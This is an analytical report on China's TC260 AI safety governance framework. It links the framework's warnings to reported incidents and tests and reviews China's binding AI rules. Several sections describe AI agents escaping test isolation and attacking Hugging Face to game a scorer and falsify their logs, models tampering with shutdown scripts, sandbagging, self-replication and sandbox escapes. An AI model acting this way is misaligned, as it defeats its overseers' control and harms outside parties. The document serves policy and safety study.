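Differences between the versions are good evidence of what the drafters noticed. Synthetic data and agents' memory were added because someone thought they belonged in the text and a committee of specialists accepted them. Such changes can also be early signs of technical standards. Sheehan and Singer point out that in January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it.

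The framework's drafters were not the same each year, so a new entry may reflect a new concern in government or simply a new author with a different speciality. China's computer emergency response centre organized the work on version 2.0, according to the official announcement that Geopolitechs translated. The notice on version 3.0 names two other bodies and doesn't mention the centre.

If TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, a warning about human survival might be chiefly diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for version 2.0, which came with an official English translation and called for international cooperation. They concluded that the main audience was domestic, because the first version had led to Chinese standards and because TC260 released the second at Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations a week later. Version 3.0 had the same kind of launch and also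 came with a translation. Its principles name an international organization, which makes it look slightly more diplomatic than its predecessors, but not enough to overturn Sheehan and Singer's conclusion.

The space a topic gets in the text is a poor guide to its priority for the government. In 2024, "information and content safety" was one of 26 entries and got about as much space as information cocoons, yet Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules up to 2025.

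A subject can get less coverage in a later version because the government has already dealt with it. In 2024 TC260 called for rules on labelling AI-generated content, and by autumn 2025 some labelling standards were in force, so shorter coverage of labelling in a later version could be a sign of success.

TC260 explicitly put the innovative development of AI first in 2024 and has kept that priority almost unchanged in 2026. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that in practice, too, China gave more weight to development than to risk, but they based this on more than the framework.

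The texts contain even less about money and enforcement. Version 1.0 called for emergency drills and the training of top AI safety specialists, but set no budget or deadline for either and named no ministry to carry them out. Checking whether anyone held a drill would require records from the agencies concerned.

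## Incidents and tests behind the framework's warnings

The framework's warnings about disobedient models are easier to check than its plans because most of the evidence behind them is public. TC260 credits its cases only to "industry reports" and "research and tests", but the wording and dates suggest likely sources, including OpenAI's disclosures and experiments by Palisade Research and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also ran relevant tests.

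TC260 has not confirmed any of the matches in this table. All of them are inferences.

| TC260's claim | Likely source (inferred) | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Models altered or disabled a shutdown script | Palisade Research's tests, 2025 | Strong: the tests used such a script |
| Models noticed a test and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done | Apollo Research's tests, 2024 and 2025 | Strong for doing worse; the concealment could come from several places |
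| Models left isolation and entered real systems to raise their scores | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Very strong |
| Models completed multistep attack simulations | AISI's simulated networks, from April 2026 | Plausible, but others run similar tests |
| Models got past test limits and connected to outside networks | The OpenAI case, perhaps with Kimi K3, August 2026 | Plausible |

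### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. A few days later, on 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent had come from one of its own tests, according to China Newsweek's *巨头慌了* (2026). OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had deliberately loosened their safety restrictions but kept the models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

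OpenAI then let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

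The incident began with agents stuck on impossible tasks, because the test included some flaws that nobody could exploit. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built the check that the agents were trying to get around.

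China's Ministry of State Security had given a different account on 5 August. In its *AI开始“自己做决定”* (2026), a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, breaks into a database of test answers to raise its score. TC260's phrase about raising scores fits both accounts. The METR report came out on 26 August, and IT时报's *为了考100分AI决定自己“越狱”* (2026) gave the report's figures in Chinese on 8 September, six days before the framework's release. The drafters may well have written their box before seeing either.

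Two findings in the METR report are relevant to other claims in the box. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also tried to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained small falsified passages. One agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

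The break-in shows that agents can attack a real company without anyone telling them to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. The 700 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but the vast majority of those using the agents' message board that afternoon. Neither proportion is a good guide to the behavior of an agent that books hotel rooms, which has no hacking assignment or impossible task and should have its usual safeguards.

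The investigation had limits too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A comment under the LessWrong post blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

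METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI planned to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and alert its security team within 30 minutes of abnormal behaviour (杨, 2026, *AI模型"越狱"事件频发*). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

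European regulators reacted more mildly. In August, 方 (2026) wrote in *AI 智能体失控风险* that the European Commission had contacted OpenAI and Anthropic but saw no sign that their cases were "serious incidents" under the EU's AI Act, a classification that would have made reporting compulsory.

### The UN panel and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, devoted its first thematic brief to the break-in. It published the brief on 21 September, a week after Framework 3.0, so the brief cannot have been one of TC260's sources. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is close to the stronger meaning of *shikong*.

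Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they had done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

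Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported the cybersecurity lesson and the concern about training. It left out the statement that the panel was not predicting a severe loss of control, which made the warning sound a little more definite than it was.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushed aside ordinary legal liability. They also ask why the panel chose this incident.

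The disagreement is partly about whether to explain how the agents got out or why they tried, and poor security explains only how they got out. If OpenAI's negligence was the main cause, a regulator can do a great deal with fines and inspections. But if the training was the main cause, a more careful company could have agents with the same tendencies and avoid an incident only through luck or better containment. The METR report supports the critics' points about broken tasks and weak isolation, and the panel's point that some agents knew they were exceeding their assignment.

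Chinese academics also disagreed with one another. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Newsweek in July that people were overestimating the risk of losing control on the basis of the OpenAI case. His reason was that AI remains a tool. He did think the safety problem was growing as AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. He spoke a month before METR published the number of agents involved in the case.

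Zeng Yi of Renmin University put more weight on supervision. In 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's report, he said that strong guardrails and outside regulation would have prevented most such cases. He also said that models learn this behaviour, without any intent to harm, from the internet's many examples of people solving problems by unethical means. Zeng called for neutral bodies between companies and governments to look for risks that companies miss. The report covers Framework 3.0 and its box on self-started cyberattacks immediately after the break-in and the UN brief, which adds some support to the match in the table.

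### Anthropic's disclosures and a British test

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

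The models in the Anthropic cases can be defended on the grounds that they believed they were in a simulation and so had not decided to attack anyone, though they should have checked if there were signs that the targets were real. On this view, the Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the OpenAI case, in which agents knew they were going beyond their task.

TC260 may still have had these cases in mind, because its Chinese text says that models exploited flaws in the environment "or configuration defects" to get out of isolation. 杨 attributes the access that Anthropic's and Meta's models gained to configuration errors, at least one of them by the testing company Irregular Security. TC260's sentence therefore seems to combine two importantly different kinds of incident, those in which models worked to get out and those in which they were already connected.

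In July, an agent that AISI was testing tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who noticed the code and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It stressed that the agent had not escaped, because the institute had intentionally given it internet access.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that AISI had disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It also reported that some commentators had suspected a publicity stunt when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents a few days earlier. AISI is harder to suspect of this because it sells no models and had to admit that its own test had reached an outside party.

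AISI later tested whether the model might have attacked because it thought no real people were involved. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. The result makes an honest mistake a less plausible explanation for Anthropic's four cases, but it doesn't settle what happened in them.

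A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told 杨 that the models might already have unidentified victims. An Australian case lends some support to this concern. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for health insurance statistics without authorization and opened non-public files. 青州广电 reported that OpenAI did not inform the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. The Australian prime minister made the case public later that month, after Framework 3.0 had come out.

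### Kimi K3 and the sandbox

In a less dramatic case, Kimi K3 reportedly bypassed a sandbox during a test by Frontier Security, an American research company. The company ran the test independently, using free sandbox software from the British AI Security Institute, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported in August. Press reports that refer to a "British AI Security Institute" sandbox could give the impression that the institute ran the test.

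Kimi K3 escaped the sandbox and reached information outside it. Unlike the models in some of the other incidents, it did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026). Frontier's researchers concluded that the model lacked cyber safeguards. They also warned that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably find such a shortcut too, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. Their warning suggests that the fault is not specific to Moonshot and that the sandbox may be partly to blame.

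For Chinese regulators, the case is awkward mainly because anyone can download Kimi K3, so Moonshot cannot monitor every copy. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had also examined the model's cyber abilities around its July release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Such assessments measure what a model can do for an attacker, not whether it stays inside its test environment.

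### Models that resist shutdown

Experimenters can repeat a staged test many times and count the outcomes, which they can't do with an incident. The counts hold for the conditions they chose.

Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model saw a notice that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The researchers then checked whether the model let the shutdown script run. In early trials in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit one.

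The team later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that the models differed widely, and that some interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. Surprisingly, models were more likely to resist when they were told to accept shutdown in the developer's standing instructions rather than in the user's message.

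Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) made the main objection in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, arguing that a model told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown may be guessing which order takes priority. When they stated plainly that the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's larger study also varied how clear and strong the instruction was. This made a considerable difference, but some models still resisted.

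Confusing instructions are also common outside the laboratory. China Newsweek describes a test in which someone asked an OpenAI model to post a result on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing it on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the benchmark and spent about an hour getting past restrictions to do so. The ambiguity may well explain why the model followed one instruction over the other, but it does little to justify overriding a restriction.

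The claim about shutdown was already widely known when TC260 used it. The UN panel said in its preliminary report, published in July, that AI systems in laboratories had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down, according to the news outlet Rudaw. The drafters could have taken the claim from that report, or from one of many press articles, without reading Palisade's paper.

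### Models that do worse on purpose

Apollo Research tested six models in 2024 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Each model did multiplication problems and could read documents explaining what would happen afterwards. In one version, according to the documents, the developers would remove the model's mathematical ability if it scored above 50%. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, found that three of the six did significantly worse when a high score would have this consequence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly.

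The usual objection is that the experimenters gave the model the motive. The line "high scores lead to removal" in a document is close to a hint, and a model trained to pick up on hints may simply have followed it. The test doesn't show how often a model would think of lowering its score without the document, but it does show that a model can do so strategically, which is enough to undermine trust in a low score on a hacking test.

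TC260's version of the claim also requires the model to realize it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one sample from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models may be better at telling them apart.

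OpenAI and Apollo then tried to train the behaviour away. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the training cut o3's rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the trained model also recognized tests more often, and the researchers found evidence that recognizing a test by itself makes a model behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested, and the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

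The other half of TC260's claim, that models cover up what they have done, has several possible sources, including the falsified transcripts in the OpenAI case. METR also looked for cheating in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's findings, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and about 25 of the 44 cases of misbehaviour METR analysed involved deception.

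The 16% is a share of successes, so the share of all runs would be much lower if agents rarely succeed on such long tasks except by cheating. All 44 cases involved misbehaviour, so 25 of 44 is the rate of deception among misbehaving agents and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

### Models that copy themselves

Version 1.0 of the framework warned in September 2024 that AI might replicate itself. Three months later, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two open-weight models had done so. The researchers gave each model the software tools of an agent and told it to make a working copy of itself. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten. These trials came after the 2024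 warning and so cannot have inspired it, though they may have encouraged TC260 to keep it in 2025.

With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The more serious objection is that the task resembled installing a program, because the models already had access to their own weights and a person had told them to make the copy. They did not have to steal guarded weights, pay for a computer or hide from anyone.

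The Fudan team then tested more systems and reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) instead tests the parts of self-replication separately. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as obtaining weights, getting access to computing power and keeping a copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups. Models still had trouble passing cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat, but the models it tested are now well over a year old.

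None of these tests examined whether a model would copy itself without being told to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put 21 models in charge of simulated computer services where making copies was a legitimate way to handle extra work, and checked whether the models made too many. More than half showed a marked tendency to do so under pressure. An agent that starts 40 copies when four would do is wasteful and possibly dangerous, but it is using a power its operator gave it rather than seizing outside resources, the behavior TC260 described in 2024.

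### Chinese tests of advanced models

Chinese laboratories have tested for most of the dangers on TC260's list. The most comprehensive published tests came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had written a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory graded recent models as green, yellow or red in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. No model was graded red, and all were green for cyberattacks. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion and manipulation.

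Later that year, researchers from the same laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, a more realistic test of hacking ability, and tried it on seven leading models. AI Safety in China reported that the models completed some simple tasks, did much worse in networks of several computers, and never got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

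That conclusion held for only a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of AISI's simulated company networks, one with a planted path for attackers. This test is probably among the "attack simulations" in TC260's second box. AISI then spent five months building a harder network with no planted path. On 1 December, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* (陈, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars.

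The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could stay hidden in a defended company. But it makes TC260's warning about lagging defences look better founded than it did in September, and the 2025 tests are no longer a good reason for reassurance.

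In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published the results of misuse tests on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time.

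CAICT, a Chinese state institute, tested Chinese models, and its figures would have supported TC260's entry on the spread of attack skills. They don't support the cases of disobedience in TC260's boxes, because a model that writes malicious code on request is obeying its user. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This may be why the closest matches for TC260's cases of disobedience are nearly all American or British.

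## What the framework asks of companies and what force it has

A Chinese company that ignores Framework 3.0 does not break the law, because TC260 can only make recommendations and has no power to punish companies. The recommendations matter to companies mainly because some may later appear in standards and rules that carry penalties.

### Duties at four stages

TC260's guidelines cover the development, deployment, operation and use of AI systems. State media have described companies' duties under them only in broad terms. 央广网 reported that companies should be able to discover, locate and deal with problems. For this they need internal management rules, emergency plans, and technical tools for testing systems, identifying AI content and tracing where it came from.

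The 2025 version had the same four stages and gives a better idea of the likely measures. Geopolitechs cites examples from each stage. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model. Companies that deploy AI should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs and watermark the system's output. Users should avoid entering sensitive data or relying too much on AI. TC260 may have changed some of these measures in 2026.

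The stages depend on one another. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant starts rejecting valid claims after an update. The insurer can use its logs to find the day the rejections started, and the software company can then restore the previous version. Without the logs, neither company would know which update to reverse.

One company may be responsible for several stages. For example, a two-person company that downloads an open-weight model, builds a tutoring app on it and runs the app is both a deployer and an operator. It can test the model but may be unable to fix a flaw that came from its training, and the model's developer may not know that the company exists.

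### Tasks for government

Government departments should concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, according to 央广网's summary. In the interview that 华侨网 transcribed, state television's presenter also mentioned stronger supply chain management, alongside the "red lines" (prohibitions) on how people download and use open models.

Supply-chain management has to address two risks on TC260's list, faulty components and a cut-off of supplies, and the remedies can conflict. A bank worried about back doors would prefer a few suppliers whose software it has examined thoroughly, but if it is also worried about losing access, it needs alternative suppliers, whose software it must examine too.

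### A trial before the licence

Regulatory sandboxes appeal to officials who dislike both strict and loose regulation. *“沙盒监管”、触发式监管* (2026), from the official magazine Banyuetan, describes a trap in which strict regulation stifles new industries and loose regulation lets them get out of control.

A sandbox that opened in Beijing in June 2026 shows how this can work, though nothing connects it to the framework. Science and Technology Daily's *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展* (2026) describes a scheme in the city's economic development zone for products that existing rules don't cover or don't fit. The first trials involve robots and digital humans in commercial performances.

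A company first applies to enter, and officials look at its credit record, intellectual property, technical stability and ability to control risks. If admitted, it can put on shows under supervision, but it must pass a content review, have a dedicated safety officer at each performance, keep data and report to the authorities in real time. If the trial goes well, the company gets an ordinary licence.

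The officials have therefore relaxed the rules about who may perform, but not about what performers may say. The trial is also easy to contain, because the safety officer can stop the show if a dancing robot falls off the stage, and the damage is confined to one theatre. An agent that works across the internet has no such physical boundary, so its operator would have to create an artificial one with restricted permissions and fake accounts. TC260's heading calls for a "controllable" sandbox, which is hardest to provide for the systems that TC260 worries about most.

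### How advice gains force

The law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers. The gain in trust is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier, but few people who download a chatbot will know whether its maker follows the framework.

Regulators have used TC260's work as a benchmark before. In February 2024, the committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services. The requirements were a technical document, not a law, but TC260 told companies to assess themselves against them when registering a service and to submit the results. A company had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject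 took effect in November 2025.

A numerical threshold makes a recommendation much easier to enforce. An official can send back an application that reports only 870 acceptable answers out of 1,000, but has little to measure if the recommendation is just to "improve the model's safety". The framework did not create this route to enforcement, since the 2024 requirements came out about six months before version 1.0.

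Chinese standards differ in how binding they are. A practice guide from TC260 is advice. Most national standards are also formally voluntary, although a regulator may expect companies to meet them, but mandatory national standards are binding. In the state television report that 央广网 republished, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said industry groups could collect cases, share incident reports, and bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which rank below national ones. Some group standards might then become industry or national standards.

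### From a recommendation to a labelling rule

Content labelling is the clearest example of a framework recommendation that became binding. In version 1.0, published on 9 September 2024, TC260 called for rules and standards on labelling AI output. The CAC published draft labelling measures five days later. In March 2025, the CAC and three other government bodies issued the final measures alongside a mandatory national standard. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

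Under these rules, a company that offers an AI video generator must put a visible label on its videos and embed hidden information about their origin in the files. Platforms that distribute videos must check for the hidden information. If it is missing but a platform detects signs of AI generation, the platform must warn viewers that the video may be AI-generated.

The framework probably did not cause the rule, because five days is too short to draft a rule and China had required labels on some realistic synthetic content since January 2023. TC260 was probably describing work that its colleagues at the regulator had nearly finished. A company could still have used version 1.0 as advance notice and started building labels a year before it had to.

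The future of other recommendations is less certain. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) highlighted a proposal in version 1.0 to limit official assessment to systems above a computing threshold or in certain industries. The law firm thought this might relax requirements for everyone else. But the next year TC260 moved towards grading individual risks, so a company that had planned around the threshold would have had to revise its plans.

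Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 a "standards roadmap", which describes the framework's practical role better than "law" or "mere advice". But TC260 does not tell companies which parts of the framework the government has decided to turn into standards.

### Binding rules already in force

Most of China's national AI rules concern services offered to the public. The table covers the main ones and the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law.

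| Rule | In force since | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Assess and register public services with the same kind of influence |
| Measures for labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden information about origin |
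| AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No new duty |

To register a recommendation algorithm, a company describes the algorithm's type and purpose and submits a self-assessment. Registration gives the CAC a record of who runs the algorithm, which would help if a video app began to promote a dangerous challenge to teenagers. But the record relies on the company's own description, and a later update may change how the algorithm behaves.

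The rules for generative AI put more weight on assessment before launch. They do not cover a tool that a company develops and uses only internally, so DLA Piper overstated their scope when it wrote in 2024 that the authorities had to assess and approve all AI systems. It added that, strictly speaking, this requirement made systems hosted overseas illegal in China.

Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations focused on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on ethics, agents or AI that imitates people. China has begun to fill these gaps with newer documents, including the May 2026 opinions on agents. The News International reported that Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment described the change as a shift in focus this year from what AI says to what it does.

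China's revised Cybersecurity Law, adopted on 28 October 2025, includes a new article on AI, but AI Safety in China found no new binding obligations for AI developers in it. In Article 20, which is in the chapter on what the state will support and promote, the state promises to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. The revision also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, so a company whose AI system causes such a failure could face a larger penalty under the general rules.

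Officials can also punish misuse of AI under laws that have little to do with AI. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes the Beijing market regulator's first case against false advertising that used AI-forged images of well-known people. Deceiving customers with a fake endorsement is illegal however the image was made.

### Where the rules leave a gap

A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry figures described the existing system in a 2025 *Science* article. The group included a specialist from DeepSeek and the lead drafters of two unofficial proposals for an AI law. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they considered the system's focus on service providers good for innovation because it exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They also warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggested more caution with the most advanced ones.

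This exemption covers models that could pose the dangers described in the earlier chapters. Suppose an unreleased model escapes during testing and enters another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The laboratory would not have had to register the model as a public service, because the public could not use it. The break-in could still be illegal under ordinary cybersecurity law, but that law would apply after the damage. The framework covers the model during development, when the laboratory could still prevent the escape, but it is voluntary.

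The treatment of open models has a similar gap. A company that publishes a model's weights without running a service has fewer binding duties than one that runs a chatbot, even though it cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded. TC260's red lines for downloading and using open models seem aimed at this gap, but they apply to the users, who are numerous and hard to find.

### Plans for a general AI law

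A general AI law could put duties on developers before release. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. In autumn 2025, AI Safety in China described the government's strategy as adding AI provisions to existing laws. The *Science* article called for China to simplify and harmonize its rules, possibly through a single law.

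A single law would help companies that now have to compare several sets of definitions before launching a product, but it would be harder to change than a standard. If legislators had written it around chatbots in 2024, they might have had to amend it within two years to cover agents.

### What to do after an accident

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 released a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. The committee had called for emergency management in 2024, so this recommendation also led to a more detailed document, though the guide is not binding.

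The guide covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks such as altering a model or overloading its service. A company assigns each incident one of four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second.

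For instance, a company that runs a health app might discover that its chatbot is revealing patients' records. Under the guide, the company should already have a response team and a procedure for alerting managers, and it should have run drills. It would classify the leak, suspend the chatbot, inform the regulator and perhaps retrain the model. Afterwards it would investigate the cause and update its plan.

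The guide would help the company much less if an agent entered another hospital's network and resisted attempts to stop it. AI Safety in China found that the guide refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and never to loss of control. The company would still know whom to call through the reporting channels, but suspending a service would do little if the agent had started a copy on somebody else's computer.

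### Who checks

Officials want to combine company self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In principle, each makes up for a weakness in the others. A company knows its system best but has an interest in a good result. An outside tester is more independent, though less so if the company chooses and pays it. A regulator has more authority but can examine only a few systems.

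Spot checks deter cheating only if they are frequent or the penalty is large. Suppose a regulator oversees 800 services and can examine 40 a year. If it chose at random, each service would be checked once every 20 years on average. The regulator could do better by using risk grades to examine hospital systems every year and shop chatbots rarely. A company would then have a reason to give its system a low grade, so the regulator would have to check some of the grades too.

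All three kinds of check also need good tests, and Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre has admitted that China still lacks some of them. Without a routine test for poisoned training data, for example, an outside tester can confirm only that the company has filled in the form.

In January, the state institute CAICT also acknowledged in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defences for AI were still exploratory, that safety testing was getting harder and that traditional management methods fitted AI poorly. Sheehan and Singer consider the science of safety evaluation immature in other countries too.

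### Can guidance keep up?

A company racing its rivals has little reason to delay a model to follow advice that carries no penalty. It may also have good reasons to hurry, since local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International. And it can profit from unsafe innovation if its customers bear the damage. Wen argues that safety does not hold innovation back, because unsafe innovation does more damage and so is not truly effective. This may be right for society as a whole, but not necessarily for the company.

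The best reply is that binding rules written too early may regulate the wrong thing. Wen described the yearly versions as "small steps, quick pace", and TC260 wants governance to develop alongside the technology. Wang of the Carnegie Endowment calls China's approach iterative rather than comprehensive. The framework's history partly supports this argument, since the English text of 2024 did not mention agents and the 2026 version has a whole appendix on them.

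However, rules can carry penalties and still be revised quickly. A law could require every developer of advanced models to test whether its models obey a command to stop, and to report failures, while TC260 defines the test in a standard that it updates each year. China already regulates chatbots in a similar way, with compulsory registration and technical requirements that can change.

So far, China has made more progress on regulating AI content than on keeping AI under human control. The labelling requirement went from a draft to a binding rule in a year. TC260 warned of uncontrollable AI in the same 2024 document, but its emergency guide a year later had no procedure for it, and in 2026 the framework's demand that AI remain under human control was still voluntary. This could reflect officials' priorities, or it could be because they know how to check a label but not yet how to check whether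 a model will resist correction.

Experts disagree about how much China's political system would help in a disaster. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia argued that centralized authority over infrastructure and business might leave China better placed than the United States to respond, The News International reported. Wang cautioned that neither government appeared ready for a real loss-of-control incident. Both could be right, because the power to order a data centre to shut down within minutes helps only if someone has worked out which data centre is running the dangerous system and it is inside the country.

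## Official statements: AI as a manageable risk

Chinese officials argue that AI should develop quickly, that its risks are real but manageable, and that people can keep it under control if governance improves along with the technology. Framework 3.0, Xi Jinping's speeches and China's diplomacy all follow this argument. Officials seldom discuss in public whether their government is ready for an AI disaster.

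### Development first, with one fixed limit

TC260 calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority". One reason is that delaying it also does harm. For example, a county hospital without a radiologist may save lives by using an imperfect AI to read X-rays, if a doctor checks the doubtful cases.

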